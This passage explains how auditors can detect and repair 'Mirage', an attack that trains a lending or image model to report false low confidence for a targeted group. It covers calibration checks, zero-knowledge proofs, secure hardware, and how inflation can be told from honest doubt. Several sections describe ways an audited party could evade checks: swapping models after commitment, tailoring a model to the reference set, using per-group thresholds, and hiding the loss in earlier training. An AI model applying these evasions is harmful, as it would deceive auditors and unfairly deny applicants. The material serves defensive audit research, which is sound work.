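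The software that calculates calibration error can also create false differences between groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) describes a case from an audit of a deepfake detector, a program that estimates the probability that an image of a face is fake. An early version of the work reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and whether the skin looked shiny. Biswas later traced them to how the software that calculated the error handled tied scores.

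The program sorted the images by score and cut the list into bins of equal size. It kept images with the same score in file order. Suppose 100 images all have a score of 0.80 and 80 of them are fake, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If the file lists the fakes first and the program makes ten bins of ten, the first eight bins contain only fake images and the last two only real ones. The error is 0.20 in each of the first eight bins and 0.80 in each of the other two, so the reported ECE is 0.32 instead of zero. In one of Biswas's cases, the program reported an ECE of 0.268 when the correct value was 0.008.

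After the correction, the error for middle-aged people, which had been the highest of any group, fell from 0.115 to 0.066, and no difference between groups remained statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the detector is equally calibrated for everyone, because the test images showed only 70 people. The gap between the worst age group and the whole set was 0.045, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.018 to 0.062, so a gap of 0.06 remains possible.

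Breaking ties at random or keeping tied scores together fixes the fault. The equal-width bins in Rabanser and colleagues' audit avoid it because equal scores always fall into the same bin. An auditor who uses bins with equal numbers of scores should watch for it if a lender rounds its confidences to two decimal places, which creates many ties.

Biswas's data contained many video frames of each person, and frames of one face tend to share the same errors. Biswas therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling people instead of frames. A loan auditor whose data includes repeat applications likewise needs to resample applicants instead of applications. The 20 cases that would expose the loan attack must come from 20 different applicants, because several applications from one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people.

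### When the doubt is accurate but avoidable

A perfectly calibrated model can still give its users very little information. Dey and colleagues describe a model that reports 0.80 confidence in every answer and is right 80 per cent of the time. All of its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict exactly which answers would be wrong.

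The version of Mirage with ε = 0 exploits this by reducing accuracy along with confidence. A lender could get a similar result by withholding useful information about one group during training and then recalibrating the model. The recalibrated model would pass even a subgroup calibration check.

Biswas's results suggest that the recalibration would be easy. One detector ranked fake images from a particular generator above real images only 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, yet recalibrating it on labelled images from the same source reduced its ECE from 0.475 to 0.015. About 100 labelled frames were usually enough to lower the ECE to between 0.03 and 0.05, however weak the detector was.

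Dey and colleagues split a model's average squared error into parts that show what a calibration check can and cannot detect:

squared error = noise + hidden information + calibration error

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best use of all available information. Hidden information is the predictable variation in outcomes that the model's score doesn't reflect. Recalibration changes only the last term, the squared gap between the score and the actual rate at each score.

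Suppose 60 per cent of a group repay, and a good model can sort the group into people with a 94 per cent chance of repaying and people with a 6 per cent chance. The table compares that model with a Mirage version and with a weakened model that gives everyone a 60 per cent chance.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Noise | Hidden information | Calibration error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
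| Good | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Mirage | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.172 |
| Weakened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.184 | 0 | 0.240 |

Mirage and the weakened model both refer the whole group at an abstention threshold of 0.30. The weakened model makes worse predictions, but only Mirage fails a calibration check.

An auditor can detect the weakened model by training a separate model on independent data with the same fields and outcomes, then running both on the same people. In this example, a good independent model would be right 94 per cent of the time, compared with the weakened model's 60 per cent, and would refer nobody in the group.

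The comparison should also cover applicants outside the group, since a lender's model may be poor in general. Suppose the lender's model refers 60 per cent of the group and 12 per cent of other applicants, while the auditor's model refers 15 and 10 per cent at the same threshold. The two models refer other applicants at similar rates, so the extra uncertainty is specific to the group. If both models referred 60 per cent of the group, its members would probably be hard to predict from the available information.

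Dey and colleagues provide some indirect support for this method. On 598 mathematics problems, recalibration reduced the squared error of a language model's confidence from 0.213 to 0.197. When the same model judged each answer in a second pass, its calibrated judgements had a squared error of 0.155, so the second pass used information that the original confidence left out. The support is indirect because the judge wasn't an independent model and nobody had tried to hide anything from it.

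The method works only if the auditor's model is good enough. If it predicts no better than the lender's, the auditor may have had fewer records or lacked an important field. The auditor also needs data from a source other than the lender. If the lender deleted the most informative records before handing over its files, a model trained on them would be as uncertain as the lender's, and comparing the two would not reveal the deletion.

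## How can an auditor check a model it is not allowed to see?

A lender that keeps its model secret can invent the numbers an auditor asks for. Suppose the model gives the targeted applicants a confidence of 0.60 and is correct for 94 per cent of them. The lender can report 0.94 to the auditor and keep using 0.60 on real applicants. The reported numbers are perfectly calibrated, and the auditor cannot run the model to check them. Demanding the model may not work, because an honest lender can also refuse on the grounds that competitors could copy it and applicants who knew its weights could game it.

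Confidential Guardian, the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, lets an auditor test a model without seeing it. It combines a calibration check with cryptographic proof that the confidences came from one fixed model.

### Fixing the model without showing it

The lender first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which hides them from the auditor and prevents the lender from changing them later. The lender then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model outputs particular probabilities for a particular applicant's file, without revealing anything else about the model. An honest lender can always prove a true claim, and the chance of a false claim passing is negligible.

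Confidential Guardian seals each number x with a tag:

tag = key + Δ × x

The lender holds x and the tag. The auditor holds Δ, which is the same for every number, and a different key for each number. For example, if a weight is 3, its key is 20 and Δ is 7, the tag is 20 + 7 × 3 = 41. To pass the weight off as 4, the lender would need a tag of 48, which it can't work out without Δ. The auditor can't work out the weight from 20 and 7 alone. Real keys come from a range so large that guessing is impractical.

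The two sides can also add sealed numbers without opening them. Suppose a second weight of 5 has a key of 11 and a tag of 46. Adding these to the first weight, key and tag gives 8, 31 and 87, and the check still holds because 31 + 7 × 8 = 87. Addition therefore takes almost no work, while multiplying two sealed numbers takes extra work between the two sides. Calibration error consists mostly of sums, so running the neural network takes nearly all the work.

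### The audit step by step

1. The lender commits to its model. The auditor supplies the reference set, and the lender commits to each file and its known outcome.
2. For each case, the lender proves that the committed model produces the sealed probabilities. The highest of these is the confidence.
3. The lender proves which bin the case belongs in, by multiplying the confidence by the number of bins and rounding down. With ten bins, a confidence of 0.63 goes into bin 6.
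4. The protocol adds one to that bin's count, adds the confidence to its confidence total and, if the answer was right, adds one to its total of correct answers.
5. For each bin, the lender proves whether the gap between the last two totals is within the tolerance α multiplied by the count.
6. The two sides open a single result, which is "pass" if every bin is within the tolerance and "fail" otherwise.

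The auditor knows whose file it is checking, so if it saw which bin the case entered, it would learn roughly how confident the model was about that person. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues keep the totals in a kind of array that lets the lender prove it updated the right entry without revealing which one.

The algorithm's stated guarantee is that ECE is below α. But because it tests every bin, a model whose ECE is within the permitted limit can still fail, so an auditor cannot conclude from a failure alone that the lender exceeded that limit.

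### What a pass or fail leaves out

The auditor doesn't learn which bin failed, in which direction, or how many cases it held. This matters most for nearly empty bins. At a tolerance of 0.03, a bin fails if its only prediction is correct and was made with a confidence of 0.95, because the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.05. One prediction can therefore make an honest model fail, and the auditor would see the same result if a hundred applicants had been mistreated.

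The auditor could probably get better answers from the protocol with little extra computation, since step 2 takes the most computation and the two sides can reuse the sealed confidences. The auditor could ask for a minimum count in each bin, or test only for underconfidence. It could also repeat steps 3 to 6 for one group at a time, because it already has the files showing who belongs to each group. Changing α does not affect the running time, so if the largest bin error is between 0 and 0.32, the auditor could narrow it to a range of 0.01 by asking five questions with different tolerances. Each answer reveals a little more about the model, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues did not test any of these extensions.

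Feng and colleagues' search for an unknown group is harder to include because it trains models on the audited model's individual errors. The lender would have to either reveal its model's confidence values for part of the reference set or prove that the whole search was done correctly while keeping those values secret.

### What the proofs cost

Rabanser and colleagues give costs per case, from which the totals follow by multiplication.

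| Dataset | Cases | Time per case | Data exchanged per case | Total time | Total data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 420 | 0.033 s | 0.44 MB | 14 seconds | 0.19 GB | Measured |
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 63 minutes | 25 GB | Measured |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 2 hours | 47 GB | Measured |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 333 s | 1.27 GB | 18 days | 6 TB | Estimated |
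| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | Under 333 s | Under 1.27 GB | Under 39 days | Under 12.7 TB | Estimated |

For the two image datasets, the researchers estimated the running time by combining their software with an existing system for proving neural network inference. They simulated both sides of the audit on one laptop, so the times don't include sending data over a real network. Over a 100-megabit connection, this could add half an hour to the Credit audit and more than five days to the UTKFace audit.

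The audit therefore takes little computation for the kind of model a lender would use, but is close to impractical for an image model if the auditor uses the full reference set. The researchers suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer cases. Using fewer cases would help a lot if the auditor already suspects a particular group. On UTKFace, the attacked model was right about 62 per cent of white men, and the attack's target confidence was 0.22. Checking 20 photographs from this group would take less than two hours and 25 GB. If all 20 fell in one bin and the auditor set the tolerance at 0.19 to allow for chance, the test would catch the attack about 96 per cent of the time. An auditor who doesn't know which group to check would need many more photographs.

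### Faster proofs for larger models

Newer systems prove inference for models thousands of times larger than the one in the UTKFace experiment. Most are for language models, which an institution could also use to classify cases.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that this model produced a given reply. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 data-centre GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers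 about 16 million requests.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. But the proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A little over two audits of Credit's size would produce that many. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and a lender who wants secrecy couldn't use it as it stands.

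| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s on 32 CPU threads | Designed for private inference |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average on one GPU | Yes |

The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and the zkLLM figure comes from a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The tasks and hardware differ too much to rank the systems. FlashProve's average depends on proving requests in batches of 24, as Solberg reports, so a single batch takes nearly four minutes. An audit has thousands of cases, enough to fill the batches. At FlashProve's speed, 4,741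 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about 12 hours and produce 89 GB of proofs, compared with 18 days and 6 TB for UTKFace.

Much of that difference may come from comparing a data-centre GPU with a laptop, but software has also improved. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's technical document, that an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

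None of this gives the auditor a ready-made calibration check. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms that one token was the model's most probable next token. For a yes-or-no question, that would establish the model's answer but not its confidence, and the calibration audit needs both. FlashProve also handles only mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network, and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. It would need to be adapted for models that process photographs.

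The proofs also concern a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, because floating-point results can change with the hardware and batch size. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most probable token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. If a lender proved the calibration of one version and used the other on applicants, the audit would not cover the confidences used for those applicants.

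*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to what a calibration audit needs. It proves what training loss a committed model reaches on given inputs, and that loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns. For 512-token inputs, proving took from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a system could presumably also sort the hidden probabilities into bins, although the binning would need its own proof.

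The average loss would be a poor test for Mirage. On the loan data, lowering the model's confidence on the targeted cases from 0.94 to 0.60 raises their average cross-entropy from 0.23 to 0.54. But these cases make up only 2.16 per cent of the data, so the average over the whole set rises by less than 0.007.

An auditor who accepts weaker evidence can use checks that take less computation. Anchuri and colleagues propose a method in which the provider records every intermediate result of the computation and commits to the whole list. The auditor then picks a few random paths through the network, and the provider opens only the entries along those paths. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the list took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the opened entries took about 12. Anchuri and colleagues also tested the method on ResNet-18, the design that Rabanser and colleagues used for CIFAR-100.

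The method is fast because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how easily different models' computations can be told apart. A Mirage model fine-tuned from the committed one may be hard to distinguish from it, because the two could behave almost identically on most inputs. The provider also has to reveal the weights along the opened paths, so an audit with thousands of cases might expose much of the model.

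### Is the audited model the one in use?

Confidential Guardian's proof covers only the model the lender committed to, so a lender could pass the audit by committing to an honest model while running a Mirage model on its applicants. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) names detecting such a swap as a practical use for proofs of inference, which could let auditors and users confirm that a running model is the version third parties evaluated.

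To close the gap, the lender would have to prove each live decision against the same commitment. At 0.42 seconds and 2.79 MB per applicant, this is practical for loans. Spot checks would require fewer proofs. The lender could commit to every confidence when it makes the decision, and the auditor could later demand proofs for a random sample. If the lender used another model for 2 per cent of applicants, 150 random checks would find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, and the proofs would take about a minute in total. The auditor would also need each applicant's file as submitted, because otherwise the lender could run the right model on an altered file.

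The applicants couldn't verify these proofs, because only someone who holds the secret keys can check the tags. The auditor therefore has to take part in every proof. FlashProve and Sable produce a file that anyone with the public commitment can check later.

### Did the lender know the questions?

The cryptography doesn't prevent a lender from preparing its model for the reference set. If the lender knows the reference cases before it commits to a model, it can train on them with ordinary cross-entropy and apply the Mirage loss to everyone else in the targeted group. Neural networks' outputs vary smoothly, which makes it harder to treat two similar applicants differently, but a large network can learn many individual exceptions. The lender could also write these exceptions into the weights by hand.

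To keep a lender from tailoring its model to the reference set, an auditor can have it commit to the model before seeing the set. The published algorithm treats the reference set as public and does not specify when the lender first sees it.

A reference set also becomes much less useful after one use. If the lender retrains its model every month and makes a new commitment each time, a year's twelve audits of Credit's size would need 108,000 new applicants with known outcomes. Collecting those outcomes would probably cost far more than the roughly 13 hours of computing.

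### Does everyone face the same threshold?

Confidential Guardian tests a model's confidence, but its algorithm does not include the abstention threshold, which the lender also chooses. A lender with a perfectly calibrated model could send ordinary applicants to review when uncertainty is above 0.30, and the people it wants to keep out when it is above 0.05. An applicant from the targeted group with a confidence of 0.94 has an uncertainty of 0.06, so she goes to review. The lender hasn't inflated the model's uncertainty, so the model correctly passes the calibration check.

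To prevent this, the lender could commit to one threshold and prove, for each live decision, whether the applicant's uncertainty is above or below it. Comparing two sealed numbers should add little to the computation needed to run the model. The proof would also have to cover the measure that triggers abstention. Rabanser and colleagues use confidence, but they list other common measures, such as a case's distance from the data in a reference set. A lender that uses one of those to decide when to abstain could manipulate it without affecting the calibration of its confidence scores.

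### Trusting the chip instead

Secure hardware is another way to keep the model hidden. The lender runs the model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the code and weights it ran. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's records. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools of this kind for protecting a developer's weights and its users' data.

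The processor performs the ordinary computation, so the overhead should be far below that of a cryptographic proof. Such a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference in Sable, and uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time in FlashProve. An auditor could therefore run the complete UTKFace test set, along with the subgroup tests and searches that are awkward to do with cryptographic proofs. The lender could also run its live service on the same kind of hardware, with signed statements showing that the weights and threshold match the audited ones.

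In return, the auditor has to trust the chip's design, its software and the maker's handling of the signing keys. As Solberg points out, only a cryptographic proof gives a guarantee that rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. The difference is important here because the lender under audit may own the machine, and a lender with unlimited physical access to a processor is better placed to extract its keys than an outside hacker. Running the audit in a data centre that the lender doesn't control would reduce that risk, but the auditor would then have to trust the data centre's operator.

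### Proving how the model was trained

A proof of training could establish that the lender used ordinary cross-entropy on every record, which would rule out Mirage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update to the weights on committed data, then combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. These systems start with fine-tuning methods that change only a small added part of the model. Because every step needs its own proof, longer runs require more computation to prove. Certifying only the finished model's loss on the auditor's inputs avoids that extra computation, but doesn't show how the lender trained the model.

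Rabanser and colleagues applied Mirage during fine-tuning, so a certificate for that stage alone could expose the altered loss. But the lender could use the Mirage loss in the original training and then fine-tune honestly for a few steps. The certificate would be valid, but the model could still keep much of the false uncertainty. The auditor needs proof of every training stage, or a starting model it has reason to trust.

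Proving the whole of training may become realistic sooner for smaller models. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is widely used on tabular data such as a lender's records.

A proof of training also can't show whether the lender deleted records before committing to its data, so the auditor would still need hashes of the original records from an independent source.

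## When a model fails the check, how can deliberate inflation be told from honest doubt?

A model can fail a calibration check even if nobody inflated its uncertainty, because ordinary training can also leave a model underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failure should lead to further investigation but is not by itself evidence of an attack. They could attribute the failures in their own experiments to Mirage because they had calibrated each model before attacking it. An auditor usually doesn't know the model's history, so the next step is to rule out innocent causes.

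### What innocent causes look like

The auditor can start by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy, in the suspicious group and among everyone else. The table gives illustrative figures for a yes-or-no loan model.

| Cause | Group's confidence | Group's accuracy | Others' confidence | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy outcomes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Only three past records | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
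| Group merged with a less predictable one | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Group repays less often than it used to | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Label smoothing for everyone | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Mirage | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When a group's outcomes are noisy, accuracy and confidence fall together, so the group passes a calibration check however often the system refers its members. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome. The model has plenty of evidence, but either answer would be wrong for half of them, so it should abstain.

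Scarce data can push a model's confidence below its accuracy, as Mirage does. O'Neill and Costello use a standard formula to estimate a rate from few cases. If K of N past applicants repaid, the estimate is (K + 1)/(N + 2). For a group that really repays 94 per cent of the time, the estimate averages 0.76 with three records, 0.87 with ten and 0.93 with 100. The model's confidence for the targeted loan applicants was 0.60, which is below even the 0.65 average for a single record. The reference set alone contains 194 of these applicants, so scarcity could hardly justify that much doubt. A neural network doesn't follow this formula, but an auditor can use it to set a rough limit on how much doubt a shortage of records can explain.

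Regularization, a set of techniques that keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, is the innocent cause that most resembles Mirage. O'Neill and Costello explain that it often works by merging small groups into larger ones. Suppose a model merges 50 applicants, 94 per cent of whom repay, with 950 others, 58 per cent of whom repay. It gives all 1,000 a confidence of 0.60, which is about right for the whole group but 0.34 too low for the 50. The auditor can distinguish this from Mirage by checking the other 950, who have the same low confidence. Under Mirage, similar applicants outside the uncertainty region mostly keep a higher confidence.

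Label smoothing, another kind of regularization, affects predictions for everyone. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) concludes that it works only by reducing the confidence of all predictions, and notes that other common training losses have the same effect. The table assumes that 20 per cent of each label is spread evenly over the two outcomes. Temperature scaling should remove most of a gap that everyone shares, but it would leave the gap that Mirage creates for the targeted group. The auditor should ask the developer whether they used smoothing, because Xia and colleagues found it so common in image classification that some papers don't mention it.

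A change in the population usually makes a model overconfident rather than underconfident. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested image models on corrupted pictures and on cancer images from a different hospital. As the images became less like the training data, abstention became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the models made more high-confidence mistakes. A model can also become underconfident, for instance if a lender trained it during a recession and repayment later improved. That model would still be calibrated on applicants from the recession, whereas a Mirage model would be underconfident about targeted applicants from either period.

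### Uneven abstention without tampering

A high referral rate for one group is also weak evidence of intent. O'Neill and Costello argue that a confidence threshold makes a system abstain most often on small groups, which tend to include minorities. They divided the Adult dataset into sets of people with identical values in every field, and found that 37 per cent of non-white people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 per cent of white people.

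Abstention can also benefit groups unequally. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets of images and text on which models learn misleading shortcuts. In one, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 65 per cent in the worst group and 77 per cent in the next worst when it answered every question. Abstaining on the half of the questions it was less certain about raised those figures to 75 and 95 per cent, widening the gap from 12 to 20 points.

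Abstention helps only if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and in the worst-performing groups the models made many confident mistakes. One model detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so models can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube yet. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the model abstained more.

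Later work found similar problems. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* that abstention may reduce errors only for majority groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstention lowered the error rate but did not make predictions more balanced across groups. Methods that never abstained scored highest on five of its six fairness measures.

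An auditor who sees only referral rates or accuracy after abstention could therefore mistake ordinary unfairness for an attack. Individual predictions are more informative because they show whether the model's low confidence is justified. In the worst-performing groups that Jones and colleagues studied, the model often made wrong predictions with high confidence, whereas a Mirage model usually predicts correctly for its targets but reports low confidence.

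### Evidence of intent

If no innocent cause fits, the auditor can check whether the model's confidence drops according to a rule about personal attributes. The rule in the loan experiment covered only applicants under 35. An auditor who can query the model could therefore take the file of a targeted 34-year-old, change only the age to 36, and see whether confidence rises from about 0.60 towards 0.94. This test doesn't require knowing who repaid, so it would work even for applicants who never received a loan.

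Models built from decision trees change their output abruptly at many cut-offs, so a sharp jump isn't proof of deliberate inflation. The auditor should compare the jump at age 35 with the jumps at other ages. Mirage can also blur the edge of the region by lowering confidence just outside it. Rabanser and colleagues did not try this test. Dominique and colleagues used a variable-importance method that can show which attributes are linked to calibration errors, but they applied it to ordinary medical models.

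Confidence bunched at one level is a better-supported sign of inflation, because it appeared in all five of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments. Honest doubt usually varies more from case to case. In the earlier calculation, with ε = 0.20, inflation lowers two applicants' confidences from 0.94 and 0.70 to 0.59 and 0.54. But bunching also has innocent causes. A merged group can share one score, and histogram binning, a recalibration method, replaces a range of scores with a single value.

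Comparing the model with an earlier version can show when its confidence fell. Rabanser and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments but did not test whether an auditor could distinguish Mirage from an honest update. Suppose a lender finds that it wrongly recorded many defaults in one group as repayments, corrects the records and retrains the model. Confidence would fall, but so would the old model's accuracy against the corrected outcomes. If accuracy remains at 94 per cent on reliable records, the correction doesn't explain a confidence of 0.60.

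The auditor can test the cause directly by having someone retrain the model without the suspect loss term, using the same data and settings. If the group's confidence returns to about 0.94, the term caused the drop. The test needs several runs because confidence can vary with the random starting point. Rabanser and colleagues' original models, trained on the same data with cross-entropy alone, are close to such a control, but the team did not use them to investigate an unknown model. Retraining on the same data also wouldn't reveal deleted records.

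Showing that a loss term lowered confidence doesn't show why the lender added it. Training logs could provide stronger evidence of purpose. A developer who wants better predictions would normally choose settings by their effect on accuracy or calibration, but an attacker has to check that the targeted group's confidence falls low enough for the model to abstain. If a series of runs adjusts ε until nearly everyone in that group goes to review, while the group's accuracy stays high, that would be hard to explain as caution. This is an inference about what an investigator might find, and the researchers didn't test it.

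### Repairing the model

The quickest repair is to recalibrate the model separately for the group. If the model gives the group's members an average confidence of 0.60 and is right about 94 per cent of them, a correction can raise the average to 0.94 and end most of the unjustified referrals. But it may not restore the differences in confidence between individual applicants.

Suppose an honest model would give 78 of 100 applicants a confidence of 0.98 and the other 22 a confidence of 0.80. With an abstention threshold of 0.15, it would refer the 22 and make between one and two errors on the rest. If the attack has given all 100 the same confidence, recalibration raises them all to 0.94. The system then refers nobody and makes about six errors. The confidences are calibrated on average, but they no longer show which applicants need review.

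Mirage may not fully erase these differences when ε is above zero. In the ideal case with ε = 0.20, applicants with a 94 and an 80 per cent chance of repaying get confidences of 0.588 and 0.561. Recalibration could widen that gap of 0.028 back to 0.14, but it would also multiply any random scatter in the scores by about five. If the scores vary by 0.05 for reasons unrelated to repayment, the recalibrated scores would vary by 0.25 and be nearly useless. With ε = 0, the ideal model gives everyone the same score, so recalibration can't recover any differences.

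Even if rescaling the group's confidence scores succeeded, it would leave the group's members in the same order. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly improved the model's ability to abstain on the right cases. Ensembles of five separately trained networks improved that ability most, because averaging their predictions can change the order. An ensemble would help after Mirage only if its networks had not all learned the same false uncertainty.

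Another possibility is to train a small additional model on the network's internal signals to predict which answers are wrong. This could work after Mirage because the network still distinguishes between cases well enough to answer accurately. Xia and colleagues also repaired the damage from label smoothing by rescaling the logits, which suggests that some damage can be reversed without retraining. There is no evidence from a Mirage model for either repair.

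Restoring a trustworthy earlier version, or retraining without the penalty, is safer. On the loan data, the lender would lose almost no accuracy, because the original model was about as accurate as the attacked one. If the problem is ordinary unfairness, the training may also need to change. Jones and colleagues had more success with a method that minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as the system abstained more, but the method requires group labels during training.

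### Limiting abstention by group

A regulator could instead limit how often a system may abstain for each group, without first establishing why it abstains. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a classifier that meets such limits by using a separate threshold for each group, and also gives favourable predictions at equal rates across groups.

A limit on referrals from broad groups would miss a narrow attack. Suppose 2,700 of the 9,000 applicants in the loan data are under 35, and the lender may refer up to 12 per cent of them, or 324 people. It could refer all 194 targets and 130 others without exceeding the limit. A 12 per cent limit on the exact target group would allow only 23 referrals, but the flattened scores would be a poor guide to which 23 applicants needed review.

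When the doubt is honest, a limit on abstentions can force the system to give bad answers. In O'Neill and Costello's example of 100 identical people, a 12 per cent limit would require the system to answer for 88 of them, and it would be wrong about 44 on average. Retraining preserves justified abstentions, so it is the better repair when the auditor can verify that it was done properly. A limit is more useful as protection while the investigation continues.

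O'Neill and Costello propose a rule for abstention that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Their classifier checks whether each of the two possible answers is statistically consistent with past outcomes in a person's group and in the broader groups that contain it. It abstains only when neither answer is consistent. A penalty on confidence could not trigger abstention here, though altered records still could. On three public datasets, the classifier was more accurate than the standard models on the groups for which it made predictions. The method needs data divided into categories, so it would not work directly on photographs.

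### What the institution owes the people affected

These technical papers support some obligations even if nobody proves intent, though they don't establish a legal right to compensation. Rabanser and colleagues say that auditors must ensure deployed models are properly calibrated, although their method cannot show that Mirage caused a failure. A lender therefore could not justify leaving the model unchanged on the grounds that its underconfidence was accidental.

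According to O'Neill and Costello, Lenders and colleagues argue that stakeholders need to understand why a model declined to make a prediction as well as why it made one. Lenders and colleagues designed their classifier to make its rejections explainable, whether it rejects a prediction for being uncertain or for being unfair. An applicant told only that the model was "uncertain" would not learn which reason applied.

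*Classification with abstention but without disparities* assumes that the institution can accurately and fairly handle the cases its classifier declines to answer. The paper's fairness guarantee covers only the cases the classifier answers, so a lender that relies on it would also have to show that its reviewers treat the referred applicants fairly.
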